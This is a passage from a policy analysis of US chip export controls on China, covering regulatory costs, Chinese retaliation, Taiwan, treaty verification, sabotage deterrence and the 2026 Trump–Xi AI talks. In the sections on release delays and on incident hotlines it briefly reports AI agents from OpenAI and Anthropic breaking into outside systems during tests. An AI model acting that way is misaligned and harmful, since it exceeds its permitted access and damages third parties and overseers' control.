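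Astral Codex Ten estimates that laws like California's and New York's would cost a large AI company about 1 per cent of its training budget. The estimate starts from the spending of METR and Apollo Research, another non-profit that tests models, which is roughly $5 million and $15 million a year. If similar testing cost a large company $25 million, that would be about a thousandth of a $25 billion training budget. People at AI companies suggested that delays, staff and added complexity would account for the rest. A second round of rules might add another 1 per cent, and the two rounds together would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold.

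In the simple model of compute and capability, where effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a cost increase of 2 per cent sets a developer back by

$$\frac{\ln 1.02}{\ln 15} \times 365 \approx 3 \text{ days}.$$

If the true cost were 10 per cent, the delay would be about 13 days. Both delays are tiny next to the seven months that America would lose in the same model by selling China many more chips, so someone who wants America to build the best models first should worry much more about chip sales than about these rules. Astral Codex Ten adds that some safety rules could lengthen the lead by making companies guard their models better against spies.

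The estimate covers paperwork and testing, so it does not apply to rules that deliberately slow development. Amodei's waiting period would delay development by more than three days, though probably by less than its full 60 to 90 days per generation, because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

ChinaTalk's analysis of an American slowdown distinguishes between limiting what companies can use to develop models and delaying the release of finished ones. Limits on compute or automated research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Release delays would shrink it little, since Chinese developers would also have to wait for new models to copy. If China gains six months of progress from copying and following American models, and American companies delay their releases by six more months, China is set back roughly as much as they are.

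Delaying a release protects the public only from models that companies would otherwise have released too early. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests. To prevent such accidents, companies need to be more careful while they develop models, which is more likely than a release delay to shrink their lead.

### Is a national lead necessary or sufficient?

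A lead over China does not by itself make AI companies cautious. The United States has been at least four months ahead since 2023, and its companies spent most of that time overtaking one another every few weeks. The pauses of 2026 came after accidents, and most of the pauses whose length is known lasted only a few weeks. China trails by seven months on average, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic paused for anywhere near that long.

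It is harder to test whether a lead is necessary, because every American pause so far happened while the United States was ahead. Precautions that take little time clearly do not require much of a lead, since a company could follow a rule that delays it by three days even if China were level. OpenAI also stopped some of its training when its American competitors were close behind, so fear of another accident or of public anger can lead a company to pause even without a comfortable lead over its rivals.

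A long slowdown, such as Amodei's extra year or two, would probably let China overtake the United States unless the lead grew or China slowed down too. American politicians would be unlikely to accept that. A longer lead could make them more willing to pass a law requiring every American company to slow down, which would remove each company's fear of its domestic competitors. Compute denial can contribute to safety in this way only if such a law passes. In early December 2026 Congress was close to passing three bills that would tighten the chip controls, while Amodei was still asking it to regulate how American companies develop AI.

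## How China and other states respond to denial

American supporters of compute denial say they want a lead over China for the sake of safety, but Chinese officials describe the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. The day after BIS released its remote access rule in November 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United States "unreasonably suppresses the development of China's high-tech industries", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. Chinese leaders may well believe this, although a foreign ministry would probably say it about any restriction.

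In a *security dilemma*, steps one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another and provoke matching steps. Chip controls can create one even if American officials want only safety. The response premise then fails if the harm from China's countermeasures and other countries' reactions exceeds the benefit of the controls.

### When a control looks like a threat

The same chips can train a model for a hospital or for an army, so a control that slows Chinese weapons development also slows the Chinese economy. Beijing has to guess which effect Washington wants, and American officials have not always been clear. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) write that, according to US officials, the October 2022 controls aimed to choke off the chips behind China's military modernisation and surveillance, "as well as its broader economy". Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" also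 does little to reassure Beijing that the target is only military.

A control looks less threatening if it is narrow and easy to reverse. The American controls have broadened and now cover foreign-made chips, foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power. But BIS can relax them quickly, as it did for the H20 and H200. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump suggested in November 2026 that China might be able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

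Chinese leaders can tolerate such a delay in getting Blackwell chips if they expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did. But if they believe that the first country to reach AGI will dominate forever, even temporary controls could do China permanent harm, because the race might end before the controls do. Grace Werner (2024) warned in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that China might then see Western restrictions as an existential threat and try to stop its rivals' AI development altogether. On this argument, chip controls are more dangerous when American officials also say publicly that the winner takes everything.

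Some supporters of denial would reject the diagnosis of a security dilemma. Such a dilemma requires that both sides mainly want to be safe, and if Beijing wants dominance, reassuring it will not help. The United States could still offer some reassurance without giving up much. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on AI safety, as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This would not require selling China any chips.

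### China's countermeasures

China has retaliated mainly by restricting exports of minerals such as gallium, which is used in power electronics and radio equipment, and germanium, which is used in fibre-optic cable and infrared lenses. China produced 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium in 2025.

| Date | American action | Chinese action | Was it about chips? |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Chip controls since October 2022 | Restrictions on gallium and germanium exports | Yes |
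| December 2024 | Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking tools | Ban on sending gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Yes |
| April 2025 | Worldwide tariffs | Controls on seven rare earths | No |
| October 2025 | Restrictions extended to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Much broader rare earth controls | Partly |
| June 2026 | Pentagon blacklist of Chinese companies | Export controls on 10 American companies, and 46 barred from government contracts | No |
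| November 2026 | Remote access rule | A warning, then renewal of the truce on minerals | Yes |
| 30 November 2026 | Limits on foreign robots since July | Export controls on advanced robots | Unclear |

China's 2023 restrictions sharply raised the price of gallium and sent buyers looking for other suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Its export ban of 3 December 2024 came a day after Washington tightened its chip controls. Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies got round it by shipping through third countries. China's response to the chip controls therefore harmed American companies, but some companies evaded the ban, much as some evade the chip controls.

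China's rare earth controls of October 2025 had a bigger effect. The United States had just extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, later that month, and both governments shelved their new measures. China also suspended the December 2024 ban for a year. This showed that China could make Washington shelve an export restriction, although the main chip controls remained in place.

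Retaliation continued after the truce. When the Pentagon blacklisted Chinese companies in June 2026, Beijing restricted exports to ten American ones, including the rare earth producer MP Materials. *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response* (Kok, 2026) describes this as tit-for-tat. The restrictions affected particular companies rather than the whole American economy.

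The remote access rule was a harder test, because it threatened a large source of China's computing power. On 17 November the commerce ministry promised countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports. Beijing could have retaliated simply by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November it extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. It had already extended the pause on its October 2025 rare earth controls to 10 January, when the tariff truce also ends.

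Under the extension, exporters still need Chinese licences, and the December 2024 notice still forbids sales to American military users. The new suspension lasts only two months, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out to VOA in *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), so Beijing can use the same threat again in January.

The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) gives several reasons why Beijing has held back. Xi wants calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. He also seems to be counting on his relationship with Trump, who had just helped Jensen Huang return as Nvidia's chief executive after a brief resignation. Beijing is also waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that China keeps "a re-escalation switch if Washington's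 next chip move goes further".

The brief calm ended on 25 November, when Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity. Five days later China announced that exporters of advanced legged robots, their joints and related software would need licences from 29 December. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) links this requirement to American restrictions on foreign robots, though it could be a delayed response to the remote access rule. Chinese sales to the United States in the affected categories came to only $379 million in the first ten months of 2026, according to Newstream's *Čína vytáhla v obchodní válce s USA novou zbraň*, but American robot makers may struggle to replace the parts. The requirement also hurts China, since the robot maker Unitree gets more than 40 per cent of its revenue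 abroad.

China may respond more forcefully to limits on chipmaking tools. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that measures like the MATCH Act, which would press allies to restrict these tools, would probably be "a pretty big red line for China". China's restraint in November is therefore a poor guide to what it will do if the act becomes law.

### Countries in the middle

Malaysia has profited from the controls because Chinese companies rent chips in Johor, but its export permits also help enforce the controls. The remote access rule now puts much of Johor's business at risk.

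NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* describes the rule's exemption for American-owned recipients. This exemption puts locally owned data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil at a disadvantage. These countries' governments can still attract American data centres, but they have good reason to want suppliers that Washington doesn't control. Singapore has an additional problem because Megaspeed, the company accused of diverting chips to China, is based there.

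The United Arab Emirates has easier licensing terms, which give it a strong incentive to keep Chinese users out of its data centres. Cooperating with Washington mostly gets the Emirates more chips, while Malaysia would have to give up existing customers. How closely each country aligns with Washington will probably depend more on these incentives than on its view of AGI.

American controls on chipmaking tools achieve little unless the Netherlands and Japan restrict their tools too, because China can build its own chip industry much faster if it can buy them. The Biden administration negotiated with both countries. According to the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Looking back 20 years to learn lessons from the U.S.-Japan chip war*, the Dutch were reportedly reluctant because they disagreed with the United States about the threat from China and how export controls could address it. Dutch and Japanese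 toolmakers also lose Chinese customers, while much of the strategic benefit goes to American AI companies.

The MATCH Act would replace some of the effort to persuade allies with the threat of American controls. Allies might then align faster, but toolmakers would also have a reason to remove American parts from their machines. Allies may also not benefit from the truce between the United States and China. BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports that it was unclear whether Beijing would ease its rare earth restrictions on Japan, although those restrictions may not be a response to chip controls.

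### Could denial lead to war?

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence carries a "triple risk". The United States could lose the race, the race could cause a war, or humanity could lose control of AI. They oppose racing as a whole rather than chip controls in particular, but they treat the loosening of those controls as a sign that Washington has not fully committed to a race.

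They think war could start in several ways. States might automate military decisions and leave themselves less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. A state that expects to fall permanently behind might also start a *preventive war*, attacking while it still can.

A simple inequality shows how denial could affect that last decision. Let $p$ be the share of what is at stake that China expects to secure by acting now, $q$ the share it expects if it waits, and $c$ the cost of acting. China gains by acting if

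$$p - c > q.$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.4. China gains by acting only if it loses less than 0.1 in doing so. If denial lowers $q$ to 0.1, China gains by acting as long as it loses less than 0.4. These numbers are invented, and China would lose far more than 0.4 in a nuclear war. But the example suggests that denial could make kinds of coercion that carry smaller losses more attractive, even if it never made an all-out attack sensible.

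Rendall and colleagues themselves give good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy an AI programme, and China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. The researchers think the danger of an attack would be greatest if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. A larger American lead could be both most valuable and most dangerous at that point.

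Leaders could also misjudge $q$. Rendall and colleagues, with American technology companies in mind, cite the political scientist Jack Snyder on past cases in which groups that had inside information and stood to gain from competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. Chinese chipmakers have a similar interest, because they sell more when their government distrusts foreign suppliers. If both governments listen to such groups, each may think waiting is riskier than it is.

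The usual historical parallel is Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil, but the parallel is weaker than it sounds. The investor Ray Dalio told Bloomberg that "chips is like oil back then" (Fortune, 2023). ChinaTalk's *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII* discusses how "temporal claustrophobia", the feeling that time is running out, leads states to start wars. But Japan's existing ships and aircraft would have stopped without oil, whereas China's armed forces can fight without the latest AI chips. Japan could also seize oil fields in the Dutch East Indies, but China could not keep Taiwan's most advanced chip factories running for long without foreign machines, parts and software.

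### Taiwan's chips as a shield or a target

TSMC's factories make nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. Many people have thought this gives Taiwan a "silicon shield", because an attack would cut off chips that China needs too. War on the Rocks published a version of this argument. In that version, ordinary trade deters war only weakly, since a country can conquer what it used to buy. Chips are different because no country controls the whole supply chain, and conquering Taiwan would not give China control of the Dutch machines or American software that chipmaking requires.

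Denial weakens this shield, at least for AI chips. If China cannot buy what TSMC makes for Nvidia, it loses less when production stops. As a rough illustration, IFP's forecasts imply that in 2027 the United States would add more than 65 million H100-equivalents and China about 4.2 million, of which Chinese companies would make 1.3 million. If every American chip came from Taiwan and a war stopped all production there, China would lose about 2.9 million new H100-equivalents and the United States about 65 million. China would then be adding more compute than the United States, though the chips America already has would keep it ahead for some time.

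China could gain in relative terms from shutting down TSMC, even without capturing it. Denial increases that gain because it already deprives China of most of the AI chips it would lose in a shutdown. But a war would also disrupt China's trade and its supply of ordinary chips for phones, cars and factories, and could destroy much of its navy. These losses would outweigh the relative gain in AI chips unless Beijing cared about AI far more than its public plans suggest.

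A blockade or quarantine is more plausible than an invasion. In *Defending Taiwan*, Eyck Freymann considers the most dangerous scenario to be a Chinese attempt to make Taiwan give in without firing a shot. Washington would then have to choose between letting China take Taiwan with its chip factories intact and risking a general war. AI makes losing Taiwan harder to accept. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argues that a country determined to win the race cannot let its main rival control the industry it depends on. A US commitment to prevent that might deter Beijing, but it could also make a crisis harder to end.

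Little evidence links chip controls to anything the Chinese military has done. Werner's list of China's responses up to August 2024 contains mineral restrictions, help for domestic chipmakers and a $47.5 billion investment fund, but no military action. Messingschlager (2026), in *Trump's Taiwan Gamble*, attributes the risk of Chinese pressure on Taiwan mainly to doubts about American commitments, which Trump has treated as open to renegotiation. After the rule of November 2026, Beijing renewed a trade truce. Chinese leaders might be considering military responses in secret, but the available evidence is not enough to support the claim that the controls are already pushing China towards war.

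Matthew Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, considers using controls to prevent war. Under what he calls a "jet-engine strategy", the United States and its partners would restrict tools and components so that China kept relying on imported chips and had something to lose by going to war. This reasoning supports controls on chipmaking tools but counts against refusing to sell finished chips, because the threat of cutting off supply can deter China only if it is able to buy the chips in the first place.

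### Do the costs cancel the gains?

Supporters of denial can point out that China's retaliation has been limited and reversible. Beijing suspended the minerals ban after 11 months, and its strongest measures followed tariffs and the subsidiary rule rather than limits on AI chips. Supporters can also argue that dropping controls under pressure would encourage Beijing to apply more pressure. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the remote access rule as a message that America is serious about closing loopholes, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

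The record since Busan gives this argument mixed support. China has continued to add to its list of controlled technologies, as a state would if it had learned that such controls work, but it might have done so anyway. When the United States suspended the subsidiary rule, China suspended its own new controls and kept them suspended for more than a year. That looks more like a successful trade than a surrender that invited further demands.

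China's restraint may also depend on American restraint. Washington was approving H200 sales for much of 2026, and Trump reportedly put off tougher chip limits around the time of the Shenzhen summit. China's mild retaliation against leaky controls therefore doesn't show that it would respond as mildly to strict ones.

So far, the harms to the United States seem smaller than the benefit, a delay of about seven months as estimated with the simple model. The main harms have been temporary shortages, higher prices and lost chip sales. Denial has not ended talks on AI either, since Trump and Xi discussed safeguards three days after BIS released the rule. This judgement leaves out two possible harms that could still outweigh the delay. China could develop a chip industry that no longer needs foreign suppliers, though this would take years. Denial could also make a war over Taiwan more likely, and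 even a small increase in that probability could matter more than all the mineral shortages so far.

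## Using control of chips for agreement or deterrence

The United States can withhold advanced chips because only a few companies make them. A frontier training run also needs huge numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. Outsiders can therefore count chips and find the data centres that hold them. Governments could check that developers keep to an agreed limit, or trade access to chips for promises about safety. They could also watch for a project that might give a rival dominance, and threaten to sabotage it.

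Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips may be easier to control than nuclear material. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters restrict has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. About one in 400,000 chips is a most-advanced AI chip, so inspectors could ignore nearly all the others. By 2030 the largest training runs might need 5 gigawatts, about as much electricity as a city of a million people uses.

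### A limit that inspectors could check

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency to set safety standards and monitor data centres, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear power. Alongside it, countries would sign a Secure Chips Agreement resembling the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would promise not to export large quantities of advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. The agreement would develop in four stages:

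1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report every transfer to a registry. Belfield thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start one.
2. The last registered holder becomes responsible for a missing chip, and inspectors audit the registry at random.
3. Manufacturers add security features to new chips, such as a part that stops the chip from working unless it regularly receives fresh permission.
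4. Members withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

Random audits can be effective even if inspectors visit few chips. If a share $f$ of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check $n$ of them at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n.$$

When 1 per cent are missing, 300 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

Inspectors would also need to know how the chips are being used. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that replies too late may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects trade secrets.

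A 2025 RAND working paper by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, "Verifying International Agreements on AI", examines how to check compliance with rules for sites with thousands of advanced chips. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat several layers at once. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of this technology, so governments could not yet rely on it to verify a treaty.

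Hidden chips are a more basic problem. Suppose China declared 99 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's April estimate and hid the rest. At 40 per cent of their top speed, the 28,000 hidden chips could complete a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 52 days, or one of 10<sup>27</sup> in about 17 months. A high limit on the size of training runs is therefore much easier to verify than a low one.

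In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence an extinction risk, proposed a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. The treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size would need about two and a half years to reach the banned level, so one too small to be monitored could not break the ban quickly. But inspectors would have to find clusters small enough to fit in an ordinary office. That is far harder than watching a few enormous sites, and it gives up most of what makes chips countable.

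As algorithms improve, negotiators would also have to keep lowering the limit to hold capability steady. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations two years from now will match a run of 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. Negotiators would have to decide what counts as training, too. Reinforcement learning can look much like serving customers to an inspector who sees only how busy the chips are.

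### Would denial have to end for China to join?

Belfield thinks the agency would probably begin with American allies and leave China out because of general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the export controls, and fear of Chinese spying. His agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips by accepting inspections. But until China joined, the agency could not inspect data centres there, and the registry would miss Chinese-made and smuggled chips. Belfield considered smuggling fairly small in 2024, but Epoch AI later estimated an amount far too large for inspectors to ignore.

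A limit on training could appeal to China even if the United States kept denying it chips. If both countries may train models only up to the same size, and China has enough chips to reach it, the United States can't use its extra chips to train a bigger model, though it could still use them for experiments and for running more copies. The United States would therefore give up more than China by accepting a limit, and its negotiators would want something in return.

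China would also have reason to resist inspections while denial continues. A Chinese company that declared its smuggled Nvidia chips would give American prosecutors evidence, and Washington could use a full list of Huawei's chips to work out which shortages to make worse. China would probably demand an amnesty for chips already in the country and a promise that inspectors' findings would not be used to tighten the controls. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections and get help with civil nuclear power. A comparable bargain would let China buy chips for data centres that inspectors can visit. Denial would then depend on China's behaviour, but it would not have to end altogether.

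Even then, inspections would take a long time to negotiate. Soviet objections to visits by inspectors blocked arms control agreements for years. When the superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s, each checked the other's compliance from outside with satellites and other intelligence. Satellites could find a 5-gigawatt data centre, but they could not show whether it was training a model or running one.

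### Trading chips for safety promises

A bargain can be much smaller than a treaty. The United States could offer China a certain number of chips, or permission to rent them, in return for a promise to test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The value of the offer depends on how badly China needs American chips.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) doubts that the need will last. It argues that smuggling undermines the controls, that developers can improve models without more compute, and that spreading AI through society is becoming more important relative to building the best model. It also criticises Washington for changing its policy so often that allies cannot plan around it. It recommends several layers of control instead, including thresholds for training compute, limits on who may use powerful models and how much, and checks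 on cloud customers.

The article's point about algorithms is weaker than it seems, because better algorithms also help the leader. Two of its three layers also depend on controlling compute. Its complaint about inconsistency is a stronger objection to a bargain, because China would be foolish to accept inspections in exchange for chips that the next president or Commerce Secretary might withhold again. The article does not discuss trading controls for safety commitments, so its doubts apply to such a trade only indirectly.

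The case for using controls as leverage starts from Belfield's observation that advanced chips go out of date within a few years. A buyer has to keep buying new ones, so the seller can deliver in instalments and stop if the buyer breaks its promises. Suppose China is to receive ten instalments, each worth 1 to it, and would gain 3 by breaking the agreement. It has reason to comply until only three instalments are left. If Huawei's progress halves the value of each instalment, China has reason to break the agreement when six are left. These invented numbers illustrate why a bargain offered early would hold for longer than one offered after China has built its own industry.

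Rented chips may be better suited to such a bargain than sold ones, because the United States could cut off access at once. Sold chips could be cut off too if they needed regular permission to work, but Beijing would be reluctant to depend on chips that a foreign government could disable. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20.

The United States has already eased export restrictions in return for benefits other than AI safety. In the Busan truce with China, it shelved a restriction in return for easier access to rare earths. Chatham House notes that when Trump allowed sales of the H200, the US government took a 25 per cent tariff on the chips. These deals show that both governments will bargain over controls, but also that the United States may trade them for minerals or money instead of AI safety.

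Offering to sell China the H200 may no longer win many concessions. Treasury Secretary Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that there had been a "paucity of orders" from China, according to AsiaOne. Memory chips, chipmaking machines or rented Blackwell chips would be more tempting, but supporters of denial are most reluctant to give these up. The AI OVERWATCH Act, if it becomes law, would prevent the United States from offering Blackwell chips while its ban lasts. Trump seems unsure how much leverage he has. On 20 November he said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but warned that "if we're not going to sell them, they'll make them themselves", according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

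### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to achieve dominance through AI before it succeeded, using covert cyberattacks on training runs or, if those failed, physical strikes on data centres. Because each side expects this, neither should make the attempt. They call this situation *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear term "mutual assured destruction", and think it already exists.

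A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait until it is sure that one has happened. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, by contrast, a state has to attack before its rival's project succeeds, while the evidence is still uncertain. This threat works only if the state can detect the project in time and seriously damage it, and if the rival would rather accept the damage than start a war.

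Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to track advanced chips as carefully as the ingredients of nuclear weapons, mainly to keep the chips from terrorists and rogue states. They also want the United States to make more chips at home. But in their theory, China's motive for sabotage grows as the United States approaches dominance, which is a reason not to use compute denial to get as far ahead of China as possible.

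Denial gives the United States a gentler form of sabotage. If a Chinese company were training a dangerous model on rented chips in Malaysia, the US government could try to stop it by revoking the data centre's licence. China has no comparable power over data centres in Texas, so it would have to rely on hacking or something worse. This would make deterrence less stable, because China would have fewer peaceful options and more reason to fear falling behind.

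Critics doubt that states could see enough of their rivals' AI progress. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in "Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem" that chips and data centres are a poor guide to progress, because a better algorithm can make a model much more capable without more of either. A state might miss a rival's breakthrough, or launch an attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in "AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option" that spies can also learn from a developer's staff and messages. That is plausible while AI companies leak as much as they do now. But American companies are trying to protect their models better, partly to keep them from China, and better security would make it harder for China to see that no bid for dominance was under way.

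The line that would trigger an attack is also hard to define. "Superintelligence Strategy" focuses most on the point at which AI systems improve AI with little human help. AI already does part of this work, and no single event separates assistance from automation. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that governments need clearer, earlier red lines so that they have time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work with some ambiguity. It can when a cautious government controls the project, but private companies run the American projects, and one of them could cross the line before the White House knew about it.

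The most serious objection concerns escalation. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question the comparison with nuclear deterrence and doubt that threatening to attack data centres would bring stability. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider an unrestrained race more dangerous. They want rivals to agree in advance on which kinds of sabotage are milder, and to build data centres away from cities. These measures would reduce deaths from a strike, but they don't explain why a nuclear power would tolerate one on its territory. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, partly because the victim may mistake it for a technical fault. But a developer that blames a bug for its failed training run has not been deterred and will try again.

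A government could also make the opposite, and possibly worse, mistake of taking an accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers a case in which AI agents break into sensitive Chinese or American systems, as OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' websites in 2026. He finds it unclear how one government would assure the other that the break-in was not a deliberate attack, and thinks a hotline could help.

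### What Trump and Xi have agreed

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the United States and China had held their first dialogue on AI by 24 September 2026. After Xi's visit to Washington that week, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". It says the leaders agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text still uses "AI".

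Neither statement defined "incident". Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the term would cover a stolen model, a hack that used AI or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the line. These details matter because a government might not call if it feared that reporting a rogue agent would amount to admitting an attack.

Expectations for the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, were modest. Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could improve safety without requiring either country to reveal how many chips it has.

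After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but WGCU reports that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

The Chinese account was more general than Bessent's. Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's report did not mention limits on military systems, and that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would extend that agreement to conventional war.

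| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI | A human must be involved in major military actions | AI must remain under human control, with no military limits mentioned |
| Rules | "Joint guardrails" between the two countries | Closer communication and coordination on safety risks |
| Chip controls | Restrictions continue alongside the talks | China opposes the remote access rule of 16 November |

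The accounts are compatible, since a general promise of human control could include control of weapons. But China has not publicly confirmed the more specific promise, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Counting chips would not help much, because an army can switch a weapon from human approval to full autonomy by changing its software. It would help more with a limit on training, which requires large data centres that inspectors can find.

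The governments also disagree about who should make the rules. In October China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). In his speech at the Shenzhen summit, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, as Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports. Trump's guardrails would be compatible with that position if they bound only the two countries, but an agency like Belfield's would not.

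The two governments have announced no limits on training and no offer of chips in return for safety measures. Bessent presented the military understanding and the chip controls as separate matters, which makes small agreements easier but means the controls are not used as leverage. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

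Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The agenda includes trade, AI regulation and Taiwan, according to *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), a German investment site's summary of a South China Morning Post report. The trade truce expires less than four weeks later, so the leaders will have to divide their attention between AI, tariffs and rare earths.
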